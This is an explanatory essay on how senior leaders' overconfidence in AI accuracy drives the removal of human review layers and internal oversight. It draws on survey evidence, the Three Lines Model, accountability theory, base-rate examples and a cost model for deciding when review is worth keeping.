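# Leadership Overconfidence in AI Accuracy and the Loss of Internal Oversight

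## What review layers do and who decides to remove them

Most large organizations check important decisions before they take effect or soon after. For example, a benefits agency asks caseworkers to look over refusals, and a software company lets its lawyers and privacy staff delay a launch. Each of these is a review layer, a step at which a person or system other than the decision-maker can check a decision and change or stop it. Review layers, reporting lines and audit functions together make up an organization's oversight structure.

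Review costs money and delays decisions, so reviewers start to look unnecessary when an automated system seems to be nearly always right. Senior leaders decide whether to keep them, and that decision depends largely on how accurate the leaders believe the system is. Their evidence may be strong, weak or irrelevant. They then redesign the organization around that belief, and the people who used to check decisions lose their jobs, their time or their authority. The remaining checks catch fewer errors, and the errors they miss harm people until someone with enough power forces a correction. This sequence sometimes ends early because the leaders were right and the reviewers were redundant. Leaders may also remove reviewers mainly to save money, with little regard to how accurate they think the system is.

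"AI" here covers both large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and fixed rules that a computer applies to one file after another. Two of the best-documented failures, Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, involved systems that were fairly simple by today's standards.

### One claim and the people who might stop it

Suppose a woman claims a housing benefit, and an agency program compares the income on her form with her tax record. The figures differ because she changed jobs in March. The program marks her claim for refusal.

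The first reviewer is a caseworker, who can open the file, phone her and overturn the refusal the same afternoon. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions this depends on as part of a framework for human oversight. To notice a problem, a reviewer must have the relevant information, spot it and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, the reviewer needs authority, skill and willingness, and the action has to be feasible at that moment. A caseworker whose screen shows only the word "mismatch" lacks the relevant information, and one with eighty files to clear by five o'clock probably doesn't have time to act.

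Above the caseworker, a risk and compliance team reviews claims in bulk. The team might notice that refusals among people who changed jobs have doubled since a software update, which no caseworker could tell from a single file. Gaube and colleagues call the caseworker's check real-time oversight and the team's bulk review systemic oversight. They add compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Having more overseers does not guarantee more checking. When the researchers tried their framework on a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

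Internal auditors later examine the checks themselves, including whether caseworkers really open the files and whether the risk team's figures are right. They report to the governing body, which in a company is the board of directors. Its members typically meet a few times a year and have other jobs, so they rely on others to tell them about refusals.

A tribunal, an ombudsman, a national audit office, parliament and the press can check the agency from outside. They have the most power to embarrass or overrule it but know the least about what happens inside it, and several of them will hear of this claim only if the woman complains. A product launch goes through similar layers, except that an engineering team replaces the program and privacy or safety reviewers replace the caseworker. Meta chose to partly automate the work of those reviewers.

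These checks are poor substitutes for one another. If the agency drops the caseworker, the risk team can still find the fault, but only after the fault has caused enough wrong refusals to show up in the statistics. Until then, the claimant is the first person who can catch the error.

### The three lines, and who draws them

Risk managers' standard description of the internal part of this arrangement is the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. In the 2020 version, the first line is the people who deliver the service and manage its risks day to day, including the caseworker and whoever runs the program. The second line, which includes the compliance team, provides expertise, monitoring and challenge on risk. The third line is internal audit, which runs nothing itself and answers to the governing body. All three lines work at the same time, despite the numbering.

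The second and third lines differ most clearly in what they report to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that the chief risk officer, in the second line, reports how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive, in the third, tells the board how far it can trust that report.

The IIA leaves the assignment of roles, and so the decision to remove a line, to "management and the governing body". The first two lines both belong to management. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and statute requires this in some organizations, especially regulated financial institutions. Even so, the IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management". *The Three Lines Model*, a companion guide from the IIA, describes second-line staff who also set limits and policies as "in the kitchen making sausages". A chief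 executive who thinks the caseworkers' review is pointless can therefore usually abolish it, and can also shrink the team that might have objected.

Internal audit is harder to remove because the governing body hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and pays for it. That protection depends on the governing body's independence from management, and in some jurisdictions the chief executive sits on the board or chairs it.

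In *AI Radar 2026*, a survey of 2,360 executives by the consulting firm BCG, 72 percent of the 640 chief executives said they were now the main decision maker on AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Half believed their job depended on getting AI right. BCG asked about strategy, not how review is staffed, and it sells advice to the people it surveyed. But if the figures are roughly right, the person who chose an AI system often also has the power to decide how much it is checked, and their job may depend on its success.

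The IIA issued a revised statement on the Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026. Its primary audience is the board, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure remains. Norman Marks criticizes the revision in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*. Marks recalls IIA leaders explaining in 2013 that they meant the model to show where internal audit fits and did not intend organizations to adopt it as a framework. Marks thinks the definition of the second line has since become so wide that information security, finance and many supervisors could claim a place in it. Marks does credit the new text with a shift from overseeing the first line to supporting it, though the 2020 document already spoke of "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge".

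Marks closes by asking, reasonably, which decisions by a board or senior management the model changes. The model describes who should inform the board about what, and a board that follows it will at least have a source of information that management does not control. But the model cannot by itself stop a chief executive from halving the second line. The lines also do not always share their findings. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60 percent of organizations had not started to integrate the work of their checking functions or were in the early stages. Only 9 percent had a mature arrangement.

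### What accountability requires

Catching an error is different from being accountable for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article about European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An agency that publishes its refusal rates is transparent, but it is accountable in Bovens's sense only if a particular body can question it about them. Consulting claimants about a planned system does not count either, because consultation feeds into a decision and accountability comes after it.

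The consequences can be informal, and they only have to be possible. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" in the definition partly to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting people redress.

On this definition, a review layer and an accountability mechanism serve different purposes. The caseworker who overturns the refusal fixes the woman's problem without asking anyone to justify the decision. An ombudsman can press the agency for an explanation but usually cannot enforce a remedy, while a court can often do both. An agency can therefore abolish its caseworkers' review and remain fully accountable to parliament, but parliament may not get an explanation until years later, after many thousands of refusals.

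Bovens points out that accountability also works in advance, because people who expect a negative judgment adjust their policies to avoid it. This is probably the best reason to hope that a distant court or parliament can protect a review layer inside an agency. But it depends on leaders expecting errors to occur and come to light, and a director who is certain that the system is accurate does not expect errors.

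In Bovens's account, public bodies answer to at least five kinds of forum: political forums such as parliament, voters and the media; courts; administrative forums such as auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen; professional peers; and interest groups or clients. Bovens doubts that many in the last group fully qualify as forums, since they often cannot pass judgment or impose consequences. A private company has no minister who must answer to parliament for its decisions, so its accountability depends more on its board, its regulators and the courts.

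It can also be unclear who should explain a decision. The analyst who chose the threshold for a mismatch may have left. A supplier wrote the software, a manager dropped the caseworkers' check, and a director approved the savings. This is the problem of many hands, and Bovens writes that what organizations do is often the result of "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Courts tend to respond by holding the organization liable, and parliaments by calling the person at the top to answer for it. Bovens thinks it morally better to judge each official on what he or she contributed, which requires some record of who did what. Automation can leave a gap in that record. If no caseworker opened the file, nobody had a reason for refusing that particular claim, and people can explain only the design of the program.

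### Overconfidence in three forms

*The Trouble With Overconfidence*, a 2008 article by Moore and Healy, found that management research had used the word "overconfidence" for three different things. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than others. Overprecision is being too sure that your belief is accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90 percent certain contains the right answer (the length of the Nile, for example), the range contains it less than half the time.

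All three definitions concern beliefs about one's own performance or knowledge. Applying them to a leader's belief about a machine is an extension, though a natural one.

A director who watches a system handle twenty demonstration claims without an error might conclude that it is right 99 percent of the time and put it to work on real claims, where it is right 92 percent of the time. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how people judge what AI can do from their own mental models or limited interactions with it, and seldom from systematic evidence. The paper also notes that people underestimate AI, particularly where it is new and practitioners are skeptical.

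*From AI adoption to enterprise advantage*, a 2026 survey of 322 executives by EXL, a company that sells data and AI services, suggests that overplacement is common. In the survey, 76 percent of companies believed they were ahead of their competitors on AI, while EXL rated 10 percent as leaders. This gap exaggerates the mistake, because a company can be ahead of its rivals without meeting EXL's criteria. But no more than half of any group can be above its median, so if these companies are typical of their markets, at least 26 percent of them have misjudged their position. A leader who is thinking of removing reviewers has to compare the AI system with those reviewers, and can overplace the system in that comparison too.

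Overprecision is the form of overconfidence that leaders can most easily miss in themselves, because their central estimate may be reasonable. Suppose the agency checks 200 of the program's decisions and finds three wrong. The director reports an error rate (the share of decisions that are wrong in actual use) of 1.5 percent and treats the figure as settled. With a sample that small, the standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent, or about 300 to 4,300 wrong decisions on 100,000 claims a year.

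Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and forecast better. The result does not isolate overprecision, or excessive certainty, because optimism about a share price is a different error. It does suggest that talking to a colleague, an inexpensive form of review, was useful.

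Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to cure overconfidence either. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) measured all three forms of it in people trying to spot AI-generated video. Participants who used generative AI more, or reported more AI literacy, were better at the task but also more overconfident about it.

Moore and Healy also explain how someone can overestimate without any vanity. A sensible person who gets a noisy signal of performance does not take it at face value, but combines it with what he or she expected beforehand:

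belief = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × signal

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the signal gets noisier. Suppose a director expects a system to be 98 percent accurate, a small pilot correctly measures 90 percent, and the director weights the two equally. The resulting belief is 94 percent, which is too high. If the director instead expects 90 percent and the pilot correctly measures 98, the belief is again 94 percent, which is too low, and the agency keeps paying for reviewers it may not need.

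Moore and Healy measure overconfidence by comparing belief with actual performance. That works for a quiz, but it is unfair to a leader who has to decide before the results are in. For judging whether someone should have kept a review layer, a fairer definition of overconfidence is a belief in a system's accuracy that is higher, or held with more certainty, than the evidence supports. By that standard, the director was mistaken in either case, but was overconfident only if the 98 percent figure came from the supplier's sales presentation rather than from two years of checked decisions on similar claims.

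## Why senior leaders overrate AI accuracy

In several surveys, senior leaders report more trust in AI than their staff do. The surveys rarely measured how accurate the AI was, so it is harder to tell whether leaders trust it too much.

### Leaders and their staff

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI in their jobs, all at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8 percent of the 503 executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3 percent of the 2,952 individual contributors (people who manage nobody). The gap is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size.

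The figure for the 1,547 managers was 34.8 percent, two points higher than for the executives, but that difference could easily be chance. The survey therefore shows a difference between people who supervise others and people who don't, but no sign that trust rises further among executives.

Charter's question is also ambiguous. Someone may trust AI over their own judgment because they think highly of AI, or because they know little about the subject. An executive who has to approve a pension plan, an office lease and a hiring policy may be right to defer to AI on those they know little about. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that Charter also found executives were more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. Modesty about their own knowledge is a less convincing explanation for that result.

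In the same survey, 81 percent of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, against 71 percent of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, thinks this is because executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. If Elliott is right, part of what looks like overconfidence is closer to indifference. An executive who uses a figure they doubt may have judged its accuracy quite well and decided that an error wouldn't matter much to them.

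Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, asked about accuracy more directly in a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them in the C-suite. Its press release, *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), reports that 84 percent of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* splits this into 45 percent "very" and 39 percent "somewhat" confident, and explains that the question concerned output in an annual report. In the same survey, 26 percent of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. These two groups add up to 110 percent, so at least 10 percent of executives were confident despite reporting such errors.

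Accounting Today calls this "likely a false confidence", which may be right, but the figures don't establish it. The 26 percent would include a company whose auditors found one wrong number among 5,000, and its finance chief could reasonably stay confident. The confidence is harder to defend given that only 11 percent thought their data was good enough for AI use, which means many executives were confident in output from data they considered inadequate. Junko Swain, Workiva's chief accounting officer, suggests that executives are more confident about AI in the abstract than about AI in their own organization. Confidence also varied by rank. According to Workiva's full report, quoted in Associations Now's *Reports* (2026), executives were more likely than practitioners to be "very confident" in AI output that goes into annual reports unreviewed.

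ITPro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them* reports research by TeamViewer, a remote-access software vendor. More than six in ten executives would trust AI to make decisions without human oversight, compared with four in ten IT decision makers and three in ten IT leaders in the UK. IT decision makers are often fairly senior themselves, so the gap may owe more to technical knowledge than to rank. The article also cites research by Pegasystems, another software company, in which virtually all business leaders claimed to understand AI but two-thirds could not pick out an accurate description of generative AI.

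Vendors' surveys deserve some suspicion, and Workiva sells a remedy for the problem it reports. Some respondents may also not be executives. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) warn in *Firm Data on AI* that paid online surveys aimed at executives can attract impostors, who by one estimate make up as many as 80 percent of respondents. Their survey drew on panels run with central banks and a university, and the US and UK panels recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them.

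About nine in ten of the nearly 6,000 executives surveyed in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia reported that AI had not affected productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. US executives expected 2.25 percent, compared with 0.92 percent among US employees, according to AI News. The gap between leaders and staff therefore appears in the better data too, but both groups' forecasts are modest.

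Leaders also sound more cautious when a question names a use with serious consequences. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, describes a survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which only 6 percent of companies fully trusted AI agents, which act with little supervision, to run core business processes. Two technology vendors sponsored that survey and had no obvious reason to want a low number. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a 2026 survey for the software company SAS in which three-quarters of 2,700 decision-makers trusted generative AI but only 66 percent trusted agents. Much of the gap between Workiva's 84 percent and Lichtenberg's 6 percent probably comes from the wording, because "fully trust" is a much higher bar than "somewhat confident."

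### The share-price experiment

The experiment that Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders published in *Harvard Business Review* improves on the surveys by assigning people to AI at random and comparing their forecasts with the outcome. Çelebi (2025) describes the design in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. The researchers showed managers and executives a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and asked each for a private forecast of the price a month ahead. One group then discussed the stock with peers, without AI. The other group consulted ChatGPT and was told not to talk to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

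The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, only the peer group's revisions turned out to have improved accuracy. The researchers also counted forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence, since predicting $150.25 implies more precision than predicting $150. Such forecasts became more common after people consulted ChatGPT and less common after they talked to peers.

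Çelebi lists five explanations from the study. ChatGPT had data on a rising share price and probably encouraged people to expect further rises. Its detailed, confident answers impressed them. It lacks the "fear of heights" that a person may feel looking at a steep price chart. Peers restrained one another, partly because nobody wanted to be the sucker. Finally, a sophisticated tool gave people the illusion of knowing everything.

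The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two groups differed in all five respects. The first explanation has some support from elsewhere. In a talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), the finance professor Clifton Green reported that language models extrapolate strongly from past returns when asked to rank stocks, and that changing the prompt reduces the bias only modestly.

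The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds because everyone forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month, and that single outcome happened to favor people who had lowered their forecasts. If Nvidia had jumped, the same shift would have made the ChatGPT users look more accurate. The results on optimism and decimals don't have this problem. But the experiment did not compare executives with junior staff, so it can't show that executives are more susceptible than anyone else. The ChatGPT model also had no live market data, which limits what the result implies for newer tools.

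### Where the extra trust might come from

Batchelder reports Elliott's view that the biggest driver of executives' trust may be pressure to move fast and have all the answers. That pressure might explain why leaders rely on AI, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would think AI is accurate. Another of Elliott's explanations, that leaders and workers use AI for different things, bears more directly on accuracy. Elliott told Peck that AI "is really good at giving you the executive summary" but less good at giving the specific answer to today's problem, which individual contributors more often need. On this view, a chief executive and a claims clerk could use the same chatbot, disagree about how reliable it is, and both be right about their own work. The chief executive would be wrong only to assume that a system that summarizes board papers well will also decide claims well.

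Errors in summaries are also hard to spot. A reader has to know the original to notice that something is missing, and people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the original. The explanation also fits the high trust among Charter's managers, if they too mostly read overviews. But it is Elliott's interpretation of the survey, and a proper test would ask leaders and staff to rate the same system on the same tasks.

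Leaders may also overrate AI because they are far from its errors. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which leaves little time to see it fail. Asana, which sells work-management software, asked 300 executives and 700 knowledge workers to rate how well their organizations put AI to work. According to Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026), the executives gave an average score of 75.2 out of 100 and the workers 58.2. The gap was 11.6 points in organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 22.5 points in larger ones, where more layers of management usually separate the two groups. Sixty-one percent of executives said leaders had full visibility into daily AI use, compared with 36 percent of workers.

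Asana's score mixes business results with reliability, and large firms differ from small ones in many ways besides distance, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Charter's managers are a bigger problem for the distance explanation, because they work closer to the errors than executives do and trust AI at least as much. Hands-on use doesn't necessarily correct people's beliefs either. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which general participants expected to use AI on 33 percent of tasks but used it on 47 percent, with no evidence that it saved them time or effort. Sometimes leaders have no record of failures to check, however close they are to the work. In a report on AI in finance functions, KPMG (2026) found that only 29 percent of organizations track where AI adoption fails.

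Demonstrations and vendors' test scores can mislead for statistical reasons. A director who watches a system handle twenty demonstration claims without an error may still be watching a system that is wrong 14 percent of the time. Such a system would get through twenty randomly chosen claims without a mistake about once in every twenty attempts, and a salesperson can improve those odds by choosing claims the system is likely to get right.

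Honest test scores can mislead too. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains why with a simple picture. Imagine all possible tasks laid out along a line, with points scattered on it where the system's knowledge is good. Between the points are gaps, and the system's average squared error in a gap is proportional to the gap's length. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, in effect counts each gap once. Real tasks fall anywhere on the line, so they land in long gaps more often. With two gaps, of lengths 1 and 9, the benchmark's average gap is 5. But nine tasks in ten fall in the long gap, so the average gap that users encounter is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. The general relation is:

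average error in use = average error on the benchmark × (1 + CV²)

CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. If the points are scattered at random, CV is 1, and users encounter twice the error expected from the benchmark. A buyer who relied on the benchmark and a worker who complains about the system could then both be honest.

This depends on the benchmark sampling gaps evenly. A test made of unusually hard questions could make a system look worse than it is on routine work. There is also little evidence on how much demonstrations and scores shape executives' beliefs, though one anecdote is consistent with such an effect. Elliott described technology executives who use AI to build a prototype over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it into a working product quickly.

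The idea that subordinates filter bad news before it reaches leaders has the least direct support. In a survey of 2,037 working US adults by the software company WalkMe, 32.5 percent admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7 percent a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). This kind of concealment could make leaders underrate AI when it hides AI's role in good work, or overrate AI when it hides AI's role in errors.

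In a poll by ISACA, an association for IT audit and governance professionals, 43 percent of respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. That suggests many organizations would struggle to give leaders an accurate account even if everyone were candid. Some bad news does reach senior leaders. In Asana's survey, 72 percent of executives said employees used unapproved AI tools, compared with around half of workers. Many executives in Workiva's survey also knew of errors that had not been caught in time.

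Investors are the last suspected cause. A *Financial Times* analysis cited by Fortune found that 374 companies in the S&P 500 had mentioned AI on earnings calls, and most described its effects in the firm as entirely positive. Executives have reasons to sound confident in front of shareholders, so what they say on these calls is poor evidence of what they believe. They can be much less positive in surveys. Only 12 percent of chief executives told the accounting firm PwC that AI had delivered both cost and revenue benefits, according to BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026).

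Investors also do not seem to want leaders to be confident regardless of accuracy. Of the 367 institutional investors in Workiva's survey, 89 percent were concerned about AI accuracy in corporate disclosures. They might still reward a bold AI strategy while worrying about errors in those disclosures. Neither of these figures shows that investors cause overconfidence, because neither measures whether investors' approval changes what leaders privately believe about accuracy.

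Of these five possible reasons for overrating accuracy, the use of AI for summaries seems the most promising, because it fits both the gap between executives and workers and the lack of a gap between executives and managers. The argument about selective demonstrations is statistically sound but largely untested on leaders. Some survey evidence supports distance as an explanation, but one result counts against it. The evidence for filtered news and investor pressure is thin.

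### Trust compared with measured accuracy

All five explanations assume that leaders, rather than staff, are wrong. Suppose a system decides 92 percent of claims correctly, the director believes the figure is 95 percent, and the caseworkers believe it is 80 percent. A survey would show the director trusting AI far more than the staff do, even though the director's estimate is much closer to the truth.

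Staff have their own reasons to misjudge AI. Models have improved so quickly that a worker who gave up on one a year ago may be judging AI by a system the company no longer uses. Workers have to deal with AI's failures, while its correct decisions may go unnoticed. They may also have a motive to understate how well AI works. In Charter's interviews with 91 more workers, researchers found a tension between becoming good with AI and realizing how much of the work could be done without them.

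People who don't use AI may also underrate it. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), based on a survey of German tax advisers, found signs that firms that didn't regularly use AI saw slightly more scope for productivity gains after receiving new information.

Misjudging an AI's accuracy in either direction leads to worse decisions about when to use it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses between doing a task by hand and delegating it to an AI that succeeds 65 percent of the time. A worker who believes the success rate is 70 percent may rely on the AI too much, while one who believes it is 60 percent does more by hand and can miss gains from delegating.

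The closest comparison of executives' beliefs with outcomes is about productivity. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 senior finance executives, who reported that AI had raised labor productivity by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025. The changes in revenue and employment due to AI implied gains of only about 0.8 percent in high-skill services, especially finance, and about 0.4 percent in low-skill services, manufacturing and construction.

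That looks like overestimation, but the researchers think it is more likely that revenue arrives late and doesn't yet reflect better quality. They also found that CFO Survey respondents' year-ahead forecasts of sales, prices and wages closely matched what happened at their firms, so finance chiefs as a group do not seem to be bad at judging their own companies. They may still misjudge AI, which is newer to them, and a productivity gain is not the same as a low error rate.

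Some experiments measure confidence and accuracy together. *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* (2026), by the consultant Brandon Sneider, summarizes one from Wharton with 1,372 participants. Half of the AI's answers were deliberately wrong. People followed the wrong answers about 80 percent of the time, and access to the AI still made them more confident. A comparable study of senior leaders would need to use the systems they are responsible for.

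Such a study could start by asking each organization's director for a best estimate of the system's error rate and a range that the director is 90 percent sure contains it. Caseworkers would answer the same questions separately. Reviewers would then decide a random sample of recent cases again without knowing the system's answers. If the system were 92 percent accurate, a sample of 400 would measure its accuracy to within about 2.7 percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out the 98 percent a director might assume. If directors' estimates of the error rate were too low on average across many organizations, that would show that directors overestimate accuracy. If far fewer than 90 percent of their ranges contained the measured rate, directors would be too certain, even if their estimates were right on average.

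The sample should come from live cases after the latest software update, because last year's accuracy is a poor guide to a system that has since changed. Researchers should also count false positives separately. These are cases the system wrongly flags, such as an honest claimant marked as owing money, and a director who is right about the overall error rate could still badly misjudge how often they occur.

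The study should also record what each director plans to do about review before showing them the results. A director might expect 2 percent of decisions to be wrong and learn that 8 percent are. If the director then restores the reviewers, he or she had been acting on a mistaken belief. If the director still keeps them out, accuracy was probably never the main reason for removing them.

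## When a review layer is worth its cost

To decide whether to keep the caseworkers, a director needs to know which cases the system gets wrong, how serious those errors are, and how often a caseworker would fix an error or introduce a new one. The system's error rate alone isn't enough to decide this, even when it is known exactly.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a benefits agency runs a program over the records of 1,000,000 people to find those who owe it money. Two percent of them do, which is 20,000 people. The program is right 95 percent of the time about people who owe money, and 95 percent of the time about people who don't. It correctly flags 19,000 of the 20,000 debtors. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980,000, which is 49,000 people. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

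19,000 / (19,000 + 49,000) ≈ 28 percent

If a director sent out 68,000 demand letters based on a program described as "95 percent accurate," 49,000 would go to people who owe nothing. The director might expect only about 3,400 mistakes, or 5 percent of the letters. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 98 percent of people, so it would be more accurate than this one even though it would find no debts.

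The flags are so unreliable because the base rate, the share of people who owe money, is only about 2 percent. An honestly reported test score can mislead a buyer if the base rate in the test is much higher. A supplier might test the program on 1,000 files of which half are known debts, because a realistic sample of that size would contain only about 20. In that test, 475 of the program's 500 flags, or 95 percent, would be right. To get even half its flags right in actual use, the program would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2 percent of the people who owe nothing, instead of 5 percent.

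Sometimes the test also covers a different task from the one the AI will do. The health technology company Doctronic reports in *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* that clinicians agreed with its AI's treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 patient encounters. Utah has been trying out the AI on a narrower task, renewing existing prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the first physician to review a renewal the AI recommended agreed with it 91 percent of the time. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, and the tasks differ, so the gap doesn't show that Doctronic inflated its figure. But a manager who staffed the renewal checks based on the 99.2 percent figure would have planned for physicians to disagree with one recommendation in 125, when the first reviewer actually disagreed with about one in 11.

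An average can also hide a group that the system serves badly. A program that is wrong in 0.5 percent of all claims might be wrong in 3.2 percent of those from the tenth of claimants who changed jobs during the year and 0.2 percent of the rest. The agency would notice only if it recorded who had changed jobs and counted the errors in their claims separately. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report on the renewal pilot, explains that the state collected core safety figures first and planned to look at effects on specific patient populations later. That is a reasonable order for a small pilot, but the early agreement rates can't show whether the AI does worse for some patients.

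Finally, an error rate counts a payment that arrives two days late and a wrongful eviction as one error each.

### A rule for keeping or dropping review

To choose between reviewing every decision and reviewing none, a leader needs six quantities:

- *p*, the system's error rate
- *d*, the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct
- *L*, the loss from each error that nobody corrects
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one decision
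- *f*, the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change
- *K*, the loss from each of those wrong changes

Without review, errors cost *pL* per decision on average. With review, the organization pays *c* every time, still loses *L* on the errors that reviewers miss, and loses *K* whenever they spoil a correct decision. The total is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fK*. Reviewing everything is cheaper than reviewing nothing when:

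*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*·f·K*

The left side is the value of catching errors, and the right side is the cost of review, including the damage reviewers do.

Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, a missed error costs $2,000, a review costs $5, and reviewers wrongly change 1 percent of correct decisions at a cost of $500 each. If the system's error rate is 2 percent, review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $24 per decision and costs $5 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $500 = $9.90, so the agency should keep it. If the error rate is 0.5 percent, review saves $6 and costs about $9.98, so the agency should drop it. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.83 percent.

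A leader who believes the rate is 0.5 percent when it is really 2 percent will drop a review layer that gains the agency $14.10 per decision, or about $14 million over a million decisions. A leader who makes the opposite mistake, believing the rate is 2 percent when it is really 0.5 percent, will keep the reviewers and waste only about $4 million.

A leader who thinks the two rates are equally likely should act on their average, 1.25 percent, and keep the reviewers. That decision has an even chance of wasting $4 million per million decisions, so learning the true rate would be worth up to about $2 million. A careful recheck of 1,000 randomly chosen cases would cost much less, $100,000 even at $100 a case. It should find about 20 errors if the rate is 2 percent and about five if it is 0.5 percent.

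The other quantities can reverse the answer as easily as the error rate can:

| Change to the example | Value of errors caught | Cost of review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate 2%, reviewers catch only 20% of errors | $8.00 | $9.90 | No review |
| Error rate 2%, a missed error costs $200 | $2.40 | $9.90 | No review |
| Error rate 2%, reviewers wrongly change 6% of correct decisions | $24.00 | $34.40 | No review |
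| Error rate 0.5%, a missed error costs $4,000 on average | $12.00 | $9.98 | Review |

Review that catches only 20 percent of errors is close to nominal review, which exists on paper but lacks the time, information or authority to change outcomes. On these figures, it is not worth its cost, even though the system is wrong in one case out of 50. That leaves open whether to abolish it or repair it. Raising the catch rate from 20 to 60 percent would be worth $16 per decision, which would pay for much more of each caseworker's time. The catch rate can also fall without anyone intending it, since reviewers tend to put in less effort as errors become rarer.

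In the $200 case, the decision depends on whose losses the leader counts. When an agency wrongly refuses a housing benefit, it might lose $200 in staff time correcting the error, while the claimant loses $1,800 in late fees and moving costs. If the agency counts only its own $200, dropping review looks sensible at any error rate below 8 percent. A leader could reach that conclusion with a perfectly accurate belief about the system, though to an outsider it would look much like overconfidence.

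Rare disasters have the opposite effect. Suppose most errors cost $2,000 but one in 1,000 costs $2 million. The average loss per error is then about $4,000, and review pays for itself even at an error rate of 0.5 percent. At that rate, about five decisions in a million end in disaster. A sample of 400 recent cases would almost certainly include none, so the leader would have to estimate how often disasters happen from other evidence. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch disasters as often as they catch ordinary errors, which they might not.

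Often the best choice is to review only some of the files. In the debt example, the program is wrong about 5 percent of people. If the same costs apply to every kind of error, reviewing all million files would be worth $60 a file and cost $9.75, for a net gain of about $50 million. But 49,000 of the 50,000 errors are among the 68,000 flagged files. Reviewing only those would gain about $58 million, because the agency would no longer spend $9.3 million on the other 932,000 files to catch errors worth $1.2 million. A manager would be right to stop reviewing the unflagged files, provided somebody still checked the flagged ones. Similarly, for the program with an error rate of 0.5 percent, review isn't worth its cost on average, but for claimants who changed jobs it is worth $38.40 and costs $9.84.

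### When reviewers don't help

So far the numbers for reviewers have been invented. Experiments on people working with AI suggest that the real ones are often unflattering.

The best-known summary of the earlier research is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024). Vaccaro and colleagues pooled published experiments and looked for synergy, meaning that people working with an AI did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. On average they found no synergy, and the typical combination did worse than the better of the two working alone.

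This finding is not by itself a reason to remove human reviewers, though people sometimes cite it as one. Where people did better alone, it is a reason to remove the AI. Synergy, which requires the combination to beat both the AI alone and unaided people, is also a stricter test than a review layer has to pass. To justify keeping reviewers, the combination only has to beat the AI alone by enough to cover the cost of review. The experiments also all date from 2024 or earlier, so they involved much weaker systems than those now in use.

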